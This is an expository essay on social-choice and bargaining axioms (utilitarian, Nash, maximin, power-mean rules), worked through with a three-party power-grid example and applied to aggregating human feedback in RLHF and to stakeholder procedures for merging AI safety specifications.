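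Sometimes a single axiom does most of the work. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) describes several that concern only how we measure utility, yet they favor different rules:

| Axiom | What may change without affecting the ranking | Rule it favors | Choice on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero independence | Adding a constant to one person's utilities | Utilitarian | Fast |
| Scale independence | Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number | Nash | Middle |
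| Independence of the common utility pace | Transforming everyone's utilities in the same way, if higher levels stay higher | Maximin | Even |

For example, taking logarithms of the utilities changes the utilitarian choice to Middle, as it did for Harsanyi's observer, but maximin's choice is still Even. A and C could discuss measurement at length and still disagree about Fast and Even.

Voting on each axiom separately could make matters worse. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) compares the main bargaining rules on these three axioms, among others:

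| Axiom | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale invariance | Keeps | Keeps | Breaks | Breaks |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps | Breaks | Keeps | Keeps |
| Monotonicity | Breaks | Keeps | Keeps | Breaks |

Suppose three advisers favor the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules, and each votes for the axioms that their own rule satisfies. Each of the three axioms in dispute then wins by two votes to one. But no efficient and symmetric rule can satisfy the list they have adopted, because Nash's theorem shows that only the Nash rule satisfies the other two axioms, and it violates monotonicity.

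Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, shows that the axiom a party likes least comes close to identifying the rule it prefers. He considers two parties with no fixed disagreement point, such as roommates who will keep living together whether or not they agree on house rules. Versions of Nash's four axioms select an agreement and a reference point together, and Vartiainen drops each axiom in turn to see what becomes possible. Without symmetry, one party's gains can count for more than the other's. Without independence of irrelevant alternatives, a version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is possible, and without scale invariance, a version of the utilitarian rule is.

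The theorems are still useful to people who care about fairness as well as their own payoffs. If C dislikes Middle, Nash's theorem shows C which four claims to examine. C will probably reject scale invariance, and can argue without referring to this grid that a rule should respond when one party has ten times as much at stake. A might find this convincing, although A would have dismissed a plain request for Even.

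### Axioms that leave one number open

Axioms are more useful to a divided group when they rule out a great deal but leave a small family of rules. The best-known example uses five conditions, which *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) lists:

- Monotonicity: an option is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one.
- Symmetry: only the utilities matter, not who has them.
- Independence of unconcerned people: if someone has the same utility under two options, that person's level does not affect which option is better.
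- Independence of common scale: multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number does not change the ranking.
- The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle: moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one improves matters, provided that the transfer is less than half the gap between them.

If utilities are positive, there are at least three people and small changes in utility never cause jumps in the ranking, these conditions lead to a family of rules with a single parameter, p. The argument has four steps:

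1. Independence of unconcerned people is the separability condition in Fleming's result. It means that a rule must rank options by a sum, and symmetry means that it must apply the same function g to everyone's utility: g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ).
2. A small gain for someone at level a counts g′(a)/g′(b) times as much as the same gain for someone at level b. Under independence of common scale, this ratio can't change when we multiply a and b by the same number, so it depends only on a/b.
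3. This is possible only if g′(u) is proportional to u raised to the power p − 1, for some number p. The function g(u) is then uᵖ/p, or log u when p is 0.
4. Under the transfer principle, a gain may not count for more when it goes to someone better off, so p cannot exceed 1.

The rule therefore picks the outcome with the largest sum of uᵖ when p is positive and the smallest when p is negative. At p = 1 it is the utilitarian rule. As p approaches 0, it approaches the Nash rule, provided everyone gets utility 0 if they fail to agree. As p falls without limit, the lowest utility dominates the sum and the rule approaches maximin. *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* (2018) calls this family "arguably the most reasonable welfare functions" because of the axioms they satisfy.

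We can compare the grid specifications by averaging uᵖ and raising the result to the power 1/p. This gives the utility level that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the specification.

| p | Fast | Middle | Even | Local | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.33 | 5.00 | 4 | 4.67 | Fast |
| 0.5 | 5.43 | 4.89 | 4 | 3.32 | Fast |
| 0 (limit) | 4.31 | 4.76 | 4 | 2.29 | Middle |
| −1 | 2.45 | 4.50 | 4 | 1.44 | Middle |
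| −3 | 1.44 | 4.02 | 4 | 1.14 | Middle |
| −5 | 1.25 | 3.69 | 4 | 1.08 | Even |

Fast wins when p is above about 0.22, Middle when it is between there and about −3.1, and Even when it is lower. Local would win only above about 2.5, which the transfer principle rules out. (*Optimal Voting* (2026) includes even the infinite value of p, at which only the best-off person counts, but describes it as largely representing unfairness.)

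The parties have reduced their dispute to one number, p. A small gain counts 2^(1 − p) times as much if it goes to someone with half as much utility. The group should choose Fast if this multiple is below about 1.7, Even if it is above about 17, and Middle otherwise. People who could never settle whether they were utilitarians might still agree that the multiple is between 2 and 10, which would be enough to choose Middle.

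*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) studies how to infer such a function from data about past decisions. Simple hypothetical choices could also help. At p = 0.5, utilities of (9, 1) and (4, 4) are equally good for two people, so anyone who prefers (4, 4) must have a p below 0.5. At p = −1, (6, 3) and (4, 4) are equally good, so anyone who prefers (6, 3) must have a p above −1. Someone who has not seen the grid and gives both answers therefore has a p between −1 and 0.5, which rules out Even. A and C have seen the grid, so they could work out where the thresholds lie and answer accordingly.

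The conditions also favor some rules over others. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* requires a transfer to the worse-off to increase welfare. Moving a unit from A to C under Fast leaves the sum at 19, so this version excludes the utilitarian rule. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) requires only that such a transfer not reduce welfare, so the utilitarian rule passes. A could reasonably object to the stricter wording before agreeing to anything else. C also has grounds to object, because maximin is only a limit of the family. It breaks monotonicity as stated here, because a gain for the better-off alone does not raise the minimum.

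Independence of common scale also allows the parties to change units only if they all make the same change, so they must agree on how C's units compare with A's before p means anything. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) describes weighted versions of the axioms that lead to weighted power means. If the parties dropped symmetry and used these, they would have to agree on everyone's weight as well as on p.

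### Axioms for preferences between rules

*Preferences over Solutions to the Bargaining Problem* (Border and Segal, 1997) proposes axioms for reasonable preferences between rules, rather than for the rules themselves. Under these axioms, everyone prefers the Nash rule. The most important axiom, mixture symmetry, implies that if someone finds two rules equally attractive, choosing between them with a fair coin is at least as good as using any other odds.

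An example shows a connection between this and the Nash rule. Suppose an arbitrator judges results for two parties by the product of their gains. Results of (8, 2) and (4, 4) are equally good, since both products are 16. Tossing a fair coin between them gives expected gains of (6, 3) and a product of 18, the highest any odds can give. Now suppose the arbitrator judges by the smaller gain instead, so that (8, 2) and (2, 3) are equally good. The best odds by this standard give (8, 2) a one-in-seven chance, which raises the smaller expected gain to about 2.86, compared with 2.5 for a fair coin.

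A supporter of maximin who works this out has good reason to reject mixture symmetry, even though the axiom doesn't mention any rule. (An arbitrator who adds up gains finds all odds equally good and so satisfies it, which means that other axioms must exclude the utilitarian rule.)

Border and Segal's *Preferences Over Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (1995), an earlier version of the work, contained two sets of appealing axioms. Anyone who accepts the first set prefers the Nash rule, and anyone who accepts the second prefers a new rule, the weighted linear solution. Border and Segal concluded that bargainers may be able to agree on which rule to use. But two parties who accepted different sets would still disagree. Vartiainen describes the preferences in the 1997 paper as those of an arbitrator. An arbitrator can find the axioms attractive without losing anything, but C would lose a unit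 by moving from Even to Middle.

### Procedures that people support on principle

Some people do support a procedure that they expect to lose under. In *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial* (Dietrich 2005), each person names the procedure they think is right, which may not be the one that helps them. The group then applies each person's procedure to the same preferences and adopts the option selected most often.

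In one of Dietrich's examples, 14 of 30 people support plurality voting, 8 support the Borda count and 8 support the Hare system, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. Plurality elects candidate 1, and the other two procedures elect candidate 2. A vote on procedures would adopt plurality and elect candidate 1. Dietrich's method counts how many people support a procedure that elects each candidate, so candidate 2 wins by 16 to 14.

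Suppose that, on the grid, A sincerely supports the utilitarian rule, B supports minimax relative concession, and C supports maximin. They disagree on the procedure, but two of the three procedures pick Even, so the group adopts Even. The method avoids the regress here because the parties never have to choose among the procedures they named.

They do have to accept Dietrich's method, though, which he defends with axioms. If people may submit any procedure, his is the only method under which it does not matter who submitted which procedure, extra support breaks ties, and the names of the options make no difference. Dietrich himself gives a good reason to doubt the last condition. Suppose one person's procedure recommends building two houses, another's recommends one, and a third's recommends none. Dietrich's method returns a three-way tie, but one house looks like the natural compromise. The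 grid parties would have the same problem if B supported the Nash rule instead, with one vote each for Fast, Middle and Even. Dietrich therefore limits his argument to decisions in which the group shouldn't assume that some options are closer together than others.

People can also easily manipulate the method by naming whichever procedure gives them the result they want. Dietrich suggests collecting the procedures once, before anyone knows what the decisions will be. This makes sincerity more likely for the same reason that Buchanan and Tullock's voters find it easier to agree, but it would do little for a group that meets to make one decision about one grid. Dietrich also accepts a referee's objection that the method considers only what a procedure chooses, not how it chooses, while committed democrats may object to a benevolent dictator even if he always does what the majority wants.

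### Choosing a rule from a list of criteria

The political scientist Hannu Nurmi proposed asking voters to rank criteria instead of voting rules. *Ranking alternatives from opinions on criteria* (Suzuki, Moretti and Aleandri, 2025) works through an example with seven voting rules, six criteria and three voters. Each criterion first gets a Borda score from the voters' rankings. One of Nurmi's methods keeps the rules that satisfy the highest-scoring criterion, then those that also satisfy the next, and stops before none are left. The other adds up the scores of the criteria each rule satisfies. Both methods select Copeland's rule, which ranks options by their head-to-head wins, and Kemeny's rule. These two rules satisfy the same five of the six criteria, so the criteria don't distinguish between them.

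But three of the six criteria are about head-to-head majorities. If we delete two of them (the Condorcet winner criterion and the strong Condorcet criterion) and keep the voters' rankings of the other four, the Borda count satisfies all four. It now wins under both of Nurmi's methods, with 30 points to 23 for Copeland and Kemeny under the second. A party that expects to gain from a particular rule therefore has a reason to try to get several versions of that rule's best property onto the list.

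Suzuki and colleagues also show that a more general version of Nurmi's first method is the only method that satisfies five further axioms. A group that disagreed about how to combine its opinions on criteria could discuss these axioms, but they are far more abstract than the criteria, and few stakeholders would have a view on them.

### Whether people keep the axioms they endorse

The argument for starting from axioms assumes that people have stable views about them. Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments on individual choice under risk. In Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), *When Choices Are Mistakes*, participants could ask for an axiom to make some of their choices for them. They then chose between lotteries themselves, and could revise their decisions if their choices conflicted with an axiom they had selected. Participants selected the standard axioms 85% of the time and their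 opposites 10% of the time, and 60% of participants selected all six standard axioms. Many then changed their lottery choices to fit the axioms they had selected.

However, people who had selected an axiom were as likely to violate it in their choices as people who had not, at least until someone pointed out the conflict.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the data for each axiom separately. They found good evidence that people treat violations as mistakes for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The result for the second also held in a new experiment with 451 people. They found no such evidence for the independence axiom of expected utility theory, on which Harsanyi's theorems depend. One explanation they suggest is that people don't notice when they violate a more complicated axiom.

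Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, think that people often violate axioms on purpose. They left out the opposite axioms, because including them might have made the standard ones look better, and showed participants what each lottery would pay in the same circumstances. In one problem, the first lottery offers a 62% chance of at least €9 and the second a 58% chance, while both offer a 20% chance of €30. A standard axiom requires choosing the first. But in some circumstances the first pays nothing and the second pays €30, so someone who expects to regret missing out might sensibly choose the second.

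Endorsement now ranged from about 40% to over 80%, depending on the axiom. The researchers could clearly classify about half of the participants. Of these, 24% never violated an axiom, 24% violated axioms only by mistake, and 52% rejected at least one on purpose.

These experiments are about one person's gambles, and someone who wants their own choices to satisfy an axiom may not want a group's choices to satisfy it. Still, the results suggest that it would be better to show people the conflicts early than to have them sign a list of axioms and then announce the rule that follows. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) did this for individual choices by showing participants their inconsistencies and letting them reconsider. Each of the grid parties could likewise consider an axiom it likes alongside a case where that axiom leads to a specification it dislikes.

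### Axioms for training AI on human feedback

Developers already combine many people's preferences when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model that scores each response. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. The standard Bradley–Terry method for training the reward model assumes that people choose the higher-scoring response more often as the gap in scores grows, and selects the scores that best fit the comparisons.

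Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, points out that this treats disagreement as noise around a shared truth. If people disagree because they have different values, it makes more sense to ask which axioms the method satisfies. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested two:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one response to another, it gets the higher score.
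- Pairwise majority consistency: if some available reward function ranks every pair of responses as a majority does, the method produces that ranking.

They studied linear reward models, which score a response by adding up its features with fixed weights. The Bradley–Terry method fails both axioms, and so does a broad class of methods that minimize a convex measure of error. Without the restriction to linear scores, the Bradley–Terry method would rank responses the same way the Borda count does, and would satisfy Pareto optimality but not majority consistency.

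*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) uses an example with only one voter to explain the surprising result that a method can overrule everyone. Suppose the voter cares twice as much about accuracy as about politeness. Compared with response b, response a is one unit more polite, while response c is 0.1 less polite and 0.1 more accurate. The voter therefore ranks them a, c, b. If we limit the overall size of the weights, the best-fitting reward model gives politeness a weight of nearly 1 and accuracy only about 0.06, because the comparisons with a involve much larger differences, mostly in politeness. The model then scores c at about −0.09 and b at 0, although the only voter prefers c to b. When there are several voters, their disagreements can limit the weights in a similar way even if no one imposes a limit.

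More flexible reward models do not reliably solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both axioms can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and that Pareto optimality can fail for small neural networks. Linear models do satisfy Pareto optimality under idealized conditions, where the comparisons cover every direction evenly and the differences are all the same size, but majority consistency can fail even then.

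Ge and colleagues designed a different method that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top in the order given by Copeland's rule, but skips any response that would break unanimity or that no linear model could put in the next position. This requires each voter's ranking to fit a linear model. If three responses lie on a line, a linear model can produce only two of the six possible rankings, so real voters' rankings may well not fit one.

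Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that requirement by adding a separate correction to each response's score. They look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. When majorities form a cycle, they set aside enough majority preferences to break it but keep all the unanimous ones. The corrections cannot help with responses that nobody has compared, so in practice developers can use only the linear part. On real data from several annotators, a version designed to improve that part broke the axioms 16.12% less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model, a modest gain that leaves many violations in place.

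Pareto optimality is probably the easiest of these axioms to adopt as a test, because when a method violates it for a pair of responses, every voter has the same complaint. Majority consistency favors some voters over others. A and B share a ranking with Fast at the top, so a reward model that can produce that ranking must produce it, however much C has at stake. An auditor who required this axiom would in effect be choosing Fast, and C would have good reason to object to the audit.

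## Whether stakeholders could agree on a procedure for merging AI specifications

C would have a similar objection to any rule that somebody else picked. Stakeholders who want one specification for an AI system therefore need a procedure they would all accept, including those who expect to do badly under it. Researchers have proposed several procedures but have said much less about who should choose among them.

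### Where things stood in December 2026

The simplest way to merge several specifications is to require the system to satisfy all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system could, at least in theory, satisfy a safety specification completely. But engineers may be able to satisfy two specifications separately and not together, for instance if C demands backup power for every house and A demands that bills stay the same. Their account of specifications gives no rule for this case, though it does describe a "rulebook" for self-driving cars, which ranks the rules the car must follow. The grid parties could write a similar rulebook, but they would disagree about the ranking, because A would put low bills first and C backup power.

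In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals backed by £3.4 million, ARIA asked which voting or bargaining methods could best handle "irreconcilable differences" in stakeholders' goals and tolerance for risk. ARIA chose six teams to work on this and other questions about the technology and society. Markus Brill leads one of the teams, on aggregating safety preferences, with Niclas Boehmer, Paul Goldberg, Davide Grossi, Jobst Heitzig and Wes Holliday. They want to combine people's views about acceptable risk into specifications for a "gatekeeper", an AI that reduces the risks from other AI systems. The project supported *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, and in 2026 Boehmer and Goldberg each co-wrote another paper on collective decisions about AI.

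The programme has not settled on a method for aggregating preferences. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, its thesis of May 2026, still lists this among the open challenges. Ammann wants specifications to reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection", a standard that could be used to judge a procedure but does not specify one. She also reports that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Any method the teams produce may therefore be used first in a single power grid or supply chain rather than in a worldwide agreement.

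Meanwhile, AI companies mostly decide for themselves. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), they have set their thresholds for dangerous capabilities ad hoc and with little justification, and the thresholds don't all cover the same risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that methods for judging whether a system's overall risk is acceptable remain underdeveloped. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 0% for how it defined its risk tolerance, after finding no evidence that the company asked the public.

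Some companies have consulted the public. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as initial steps. Anthropic's project used public input to write principles for a language model. Bachmann and colleagues point out that it had no formal guarantees and did not draw on established results from social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions.

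### Who chooses the rule in the main proposals

Bachmann and colleagues want collective decisions at every stage of AI development, from whether to build a system to how it behaves after release. Before development starts, stakeholders would agree on what to measure and on a binding threshold for each measure. The developer could deploy the system only if it met those thresholds.

They suggest using the median for numerical thresholds. Suppose that A, B and C would tolerate a major blackout once every 5, 10 and 50 years. The median is 10, and C could not change it by demanding 500. Exaggerating is therefore pointless, but A and B can outvote C however badly a blackout would hurt C's district.

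Setting several thresholds this way can produce a list that nobody can meet. Suppose three parties each set limits on outages, bills and pollution, and engineers can build a system only if the three limits add up to at least 12. Party A asks for 1, 1 and 10, B for 1, 10 and 1, and C for 10, 1 and 1. Engineers could meet any one party's list, but they couldn't meet the median limits, which are 1 each and add up to only 3. Bachmann and colleagues know of no earlier work on choosing measures and thresholds together.

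They would compare procedures by the axioms each one satisfies, but they doubt that even the axiom of treating all stakeholders alike is always right, since a system may affect some people much more than others. They suggest letting a democratic body, such as a deliberative council, decide how much weight each stakeholder gets. In their model, the company that controls a deployed system is not a stakeholder, because it ultimately decides how the system works. The stakeholders could therefore agree on a rule and still need a law or a contract to make the company follow it.

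Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, give the choice to whoever designs the system. The designer maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, which they justify by Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, but can also guarantee each person or group a minimum. On the grid, with equal weights and lotteries allowed, the results would be:

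| Guaranteed minimum | Chance of Fast (otherwise Local) | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10 | 8 | 1 | 19 |
| 3 | 82% | 8.4 | 6.7 | 3 | 18.1 |
| 4 | 73% | 7.5 | 6.1 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 64% | 6.7 | 5.5 | 5 | 17.2 |
| 5.28 | 61% | 6.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 17.1 |

The first row is the utilitarian choice. The last row is the maximin choice, because no lottery gives all three parties more than 5.28. The designer can therefore choose anything between the two rules by changing the minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that guaranteeing a minimum has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who need the guarantee. Here, any minimum between 1 and 5.28 amounts to counting each of C's units about 1.45 times, the weight at which Fast and Local are equally good.

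A test of the method used data on which chatbot responses 2,387 people preferred. When the system maximized total welfare without guarantees, some people did worse than they would have with randomly chosen responses. Guarantees prevented this, but protecting a small number of people lowered average welfare. Those few would welcome the guarantee, but everyone else would have a reason to argue for a lower one.

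Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that these choices concentrate power in whoever makes them, and they leave it to others to decide who that should be. They also show that companies already make such choices without saying so. A model trained on pooled human feedback has the same average effect on people's welfare as one that answers each question by picking a labeler at random and following that person's choice. So when a company decides whom to hire as labelers, it also decides how much different people's preferences count.

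Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that AI systems should do what the people affected would have agreed to. Ideally, this is the arrangement with the largest Nash product, which multiplies together each person's gain over what they would get without cooperation. Real negotiations are slow, so the AI would usually use a method that takes fewer resources, such as simulating the negotiation or applying a rule that people had already agreed on. It would choose the method with the highest expected Nash product after a deduction for the resources the method uses.

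They favor basing decisions on agreement because it prevents one party from imposing its view on the others. But they chose the Nash product themselves, and mention alternatives, including the total benefit and the equal ratios behind the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. If C believes in maximin, an AI that simulates a Nash bargain on C's behalf has not obtained C's agreement.

The shortcuts can also change which option is selected. Levine and colleagues suggest that weighting everyone's welfare equally might be a reasonable default when negotiation is impractical. On the grid, this default would select Fast, while the Nash product selects Middle.

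Subtracting costs also removes one of the Nash rule's main attractions, which is that rescaling one party's utilities doesn't change the result. Suppose a ready-made rule would lead the AI to Fast, with a product of 80, and a simulated negotiation would lead it to Middle, with a product of 108, at a cost of 50. The ready-made rule wins by 80 to 58. If we multiply C's utilities by ten, both products grow tenfold but the cost stays at 50, so the simulation wins by 1,030 to 800.

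Levine and colleagues tested several language models on 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In half of them, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. Models that simulated a negotiation gave nearly perfect answers, while models that relied on rules used less computation but often failed the harder cases. The researchers judged the answers by their own contractualist ideal, so the experiment is evidence that models can apply that ideal, but not that stakeholders would accept it.

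### Lotteries that every stakeholder accepts

*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies how to find a lottery over the available options that meets every stakeholder's minimum standard, so that nobody rejects it. This is easier than finding the best compromise. It also requires no comparisons between persons, because stakeholders judge each lottery only against their own standard.

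Suppose that A, B and C each demand an expected utility of at least 5. No single specification meets all three demands, because Fast, Middle and Even give C too little, and Local gives A and B too little. The 60–40 lottery between Fast and Local meets them, giving A 6.4, B 5.2 and C 5.4. Any other lottery between these two specifications also works if the chance of Fast is between about 57% and 64%.

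Real stakeholders can seldom write down their utilities, so the method asks them only to accept or reject particular lotteries:

1. Propose a lottery and ask the stakeholders one by one whether they accept it.
2. When someone refuses, work out that person's exact standard by offering mixtures of an option they accept and an option they reject, and narrowing down the point at which their answer changes.
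3. Propose a new lottery that meets every standard found so far.
4. Stop when everyone accepts, or when no lottery can meet all the standards found.

If Fast is first on the list of options, the method starts by proposing Fast for certain. A and B accept, but C refuses. When questioned further, C asks for at least a 36% chance of Local when the alternative is Fast. The method then proposes a 64% chance of Fast and a 36% chance of Local, which everyone accepts, so A and B never have to reveal their standards. With few options and very many stakeholders, a randomized version needs the exact standards of only a small fraction of them, although it still has to ask everyone at least one question.

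But the order of the list matters, because the method always proposes the acceptable lottery with the largest chance of the first option. C gets exactly 5 if Fast is listed first. Listing Local first produces a lottery of 57% Fast and 43% Local, so C gets 5.7 and B gets exactly 5. When several lotteries are acceptable to everyone, the parties still need a rule for choosing among them, or whoever wrote the list will decide.

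When nothing is acceptable to everyone, the method can show why. Suppose each party demands a utility of at least 5.5. Eleven times B's utility plus seven times C's is 95 under both Fast and Local, 87 under Middle and 72 under Even. No lottery over these options can raise the total above 95, but meeting both demands would require at least 99. B and C can check the arithmetic and stop looking for a compromise among these options. Choo and colleagues conclude that in such cases the designers should change the options, for example by adding safeguards. Finding the lottery that satisfies the most stakeholders would be computationally hard and would mean overriding some of them.

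The method also relies on honest answers. C could claim to need 5.7 and get it if B honestly reported needing only 5. B could likewise claim to need 5.4 if C honestly reported needing 5. If both exaggerate, no lottery meets their demands, although an acceptable one exists. Nash's game of dividing a pie has the same problem.

### What randomizing would mean for a power grid

If the parties drew once and kept the result for twenty years, A and B would have a 40% chance of a utility of 1 throughout. The calculations above assume that stakeholders care only about expected utility. With Buchak's risk function r(p) = p², however, the 60–40 lottery is worth about 4.2 to A, 3.5 to B and 2.8 to C, so all three would reject it.

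The grid could instead follow Fast for three days in every five and Local for the other two. No one would have to trust a draw, and each party would get roughly its average every week. But this works only if good days make up for bad ones. A night without heating can burst the pipes, and a cheap day afterwards will not repair them. Engineers would also need to prove that the combined system is safe, because separate proofs for Fast and Local do not cover switching between them.

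Mixing does little to reduce the risk of rare disasters. Suppose that the yearly chance of a national blackout is 1 in 1,000 under Fast and 1 in 100,000 under Local. Using Fast 60% of the time makes the yearly chance about 1 in 1,660. A stakeholder who insisted on a chance of at most 1 in 10,000 could allow Fast only about 9% of the time. A stakeholder who insisted that the system must never cut power to a hospital could not accept any mixture that sometimes did so.

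Choo and colleagues give the example of sending 90% of traffic to a high-performing but risky model and 10% to a robust fallback. If every request is equally likely to cause a failure, this removes at most a tenth of the risk. Their approach seems better suited to uses such as chatbot answers, which involve millions of small decisions. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, developers can nearly always build such a compromise into a single model that has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as a lottery between models.

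### Bargaining power without a veil

Companies and governments know who they are, and guaranteed-safe AI would make it unusually easy for them to see which specification suits them, because they could use its world model to work out what they would get under each one. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that AI could find cases where two proposed specifications lead to different behavior. This would help people understand what they were agreeing to, but it would also show A and C exactly where their interests conflict.

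Their bargaining power then depends on what happens if the talks fail. With lotteries allowed, the Nash rule would give the grid parties these results:

| If the talks fail | A, B and C would get | Chance of Fast under the Nash rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI runs the grid | 0, 0, 0 | 68.5% | 7.2 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| A rival company's AI runs it | 5, 2, 0 | 83.9% | 8.6 | 6.9 | 2.8 |
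| A regulator imposes Even | 4, 4, 4 | 61.5% | 6.5 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| A and B install Fast themselves | 10, 8, 1 | 100% | 10 | 8 | 1 |

The rival's AI would leave C no worse off than having no AI, but C gets 1.7 units less when it exists because A and B can bargain harder. In the last row, C has nothing to bargain with. A regulator who can credibly threaten to impose Even helps C more than most arguments about fairness would.

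The proposals measure gains from different starting points. Levine and colleagues use the outcome without cooperation, which would let A and B benefit from their ability to act alone. Choo and colleagues expect many stakeholders to compare a proposal with the system already in use, which protects anyone the current system favors. Wojtowicz and colleagues use a random choice between the available options. On the grid, a random choice among the four specifications would give C an average of 5. If an engineer added a second version of Fast to the options, this average would fall to 4.2, weakening any guarantee based on it.

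Parties can also leave the negotiation more easily than before. ARIA writes on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that rapid progress has disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A group that can obtain a capable system elsewhere does not need anyone's consent to a specification. If it disagrees with the others, it can use that system instead, possibly with no specification.

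This may still give companies a reason to agree on something. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, inconsistent thresholds can lead to a race to the bottom, and Anthropic has called safety "a collective action problem". Companies that all expect to lose from such a race are in much the same position as Gauthier's factories. They share an interest in ending the race, but a company that is ahead will want different thresholds from one that is catching up.

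### Who counts as a stakeholder

Bachmann and colleagues count everyone a system affects, often including the general public, and accept that advocacy groups or regulators may have to speak for people without technical knowledge. They do not specify how to identify these people or weigh their importance. On the grid, the answer could decide the outcome. Suppose C's district is really two or three separate towns, each with C's utilities:

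| Stakeholders | Utilitarian | Nash | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and one town like C | Fast | Middle | Even |
| A, B and two towns like C | Local | Middle | Even |
| A, B and three towns like C | Local | Local | Even |

Under the utilitarian rule, C should therefore insist that the towns count separately, and A should insist that they count as one district. The number of towns doesn't affect the maximin choice, but adding a single stakeholder who is worse off than everyone else can change it. If everyone must accept the decision, adding a second town with the same standard as C makes no difference, but adding one that demands 6 could make agreement impossible, so A would want to keep out groups that are hard to satisfy.

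The parties could not easily use the aggregation rule to settle this, because they would first need to know who was entitled to use it. Someone outside the negotiation, such as a legislature or a regulator, would probably have to draw up the first list. A list weighted by population could be justified without relying on this menu. But it would ignore intensity, so a town that the system barely affected would count as much as an equally large town that depended on it for heating.

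### Practical substitutes for a veil

The parties could commit themselves before anyone knows the results. Bachmann and colleagues, for example, would have stakeholders set the thresholds before the system exists. In its call for proposals, ARIA also asked for decision procedures that research organizations could write into their bylaws, which would make the procedures harder to abandon later. Stakeholders could still disagree about whether the finished system meets a threshold, and Bachmann and colleagues expect that the group may need another vote to decide.

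If the parties commit to a rule early, they do not yet know its results, but they still know that A wants cheap power and C needs heating. Early commitment seems most promising for minimum standards, because A can accept a limit on winter outages in C's district without knowing which specification will meet it most cheaply. If the standards turn out to conflict, the parties can use Choo and colleagues' method to show this and ask the engineers for better options. A rule for dividing everything above the minimum would be harder to agree on, since A and C can guess whether it will favor them.

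Parties are less certain whom a rule will favor when they choose it for many years, as in Buchanan and Tullock's account of constitutions. Recent AI progress has been hard to predict, which adds to this uncertainty. ARIA published the original Safeguarded AI thesis in early 2024, and by May 2026 it had moved £18 million to other work because AI had advanced faster than it expected. If specialists cannot predict AI progress two years ahead, stakeholders may be unable to predict whom a twenty-year rule will favor. But a twenty-year specification written for today's systems could become useless or dangerous long before it expired, so the parties would do better to fix the aggregation rule for a long time and revise the specification often.

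They could also hand the decision to a citizens' assembly, an option Levine and colleagues mention, in which a randomly chosen, representative sample of the population discusses a question and recommends a policy. The members would not be negotiating for a company or a ministry, but they would still know where they live. If a third of the population has C's preferences, people like C would have a majority on a panel of three about 26% of the time, and on a panel of nine about 14%. The larger and more representative the panel, the more reliably its votes would follow the majority that C was worried about. The organizers could ask members to choose a principle without knowing their own position, as researchers did with the tree-harvesting game. Companies and governments would still have to agree to be bound by the answer.

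An expiry date reduces how much a party can lose. C might accept Fast for two years but not for twenty, and the parties could take past results into account at each renewal. Bachmann and colleagues recommend a similar idea, temporal fairness, or balancing people's interests over a series of decisions. But a shorter term makes the results easier to predict, so the parties have more reason to fight over each renewal.

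The effect of an expiry date also depends on what happens if the parties cannot agree on a replacement. If Fast stays in force until everyone accepts something else, A will never accept anything else, and the date changes nothing. If the AI has to shut down instead, everyone gets 0 without an agreement, and the Nash rule would choose Middle from the original menu. The parties should therefore agree on this fallback at the start, before they know which of them will want to keep the specification.
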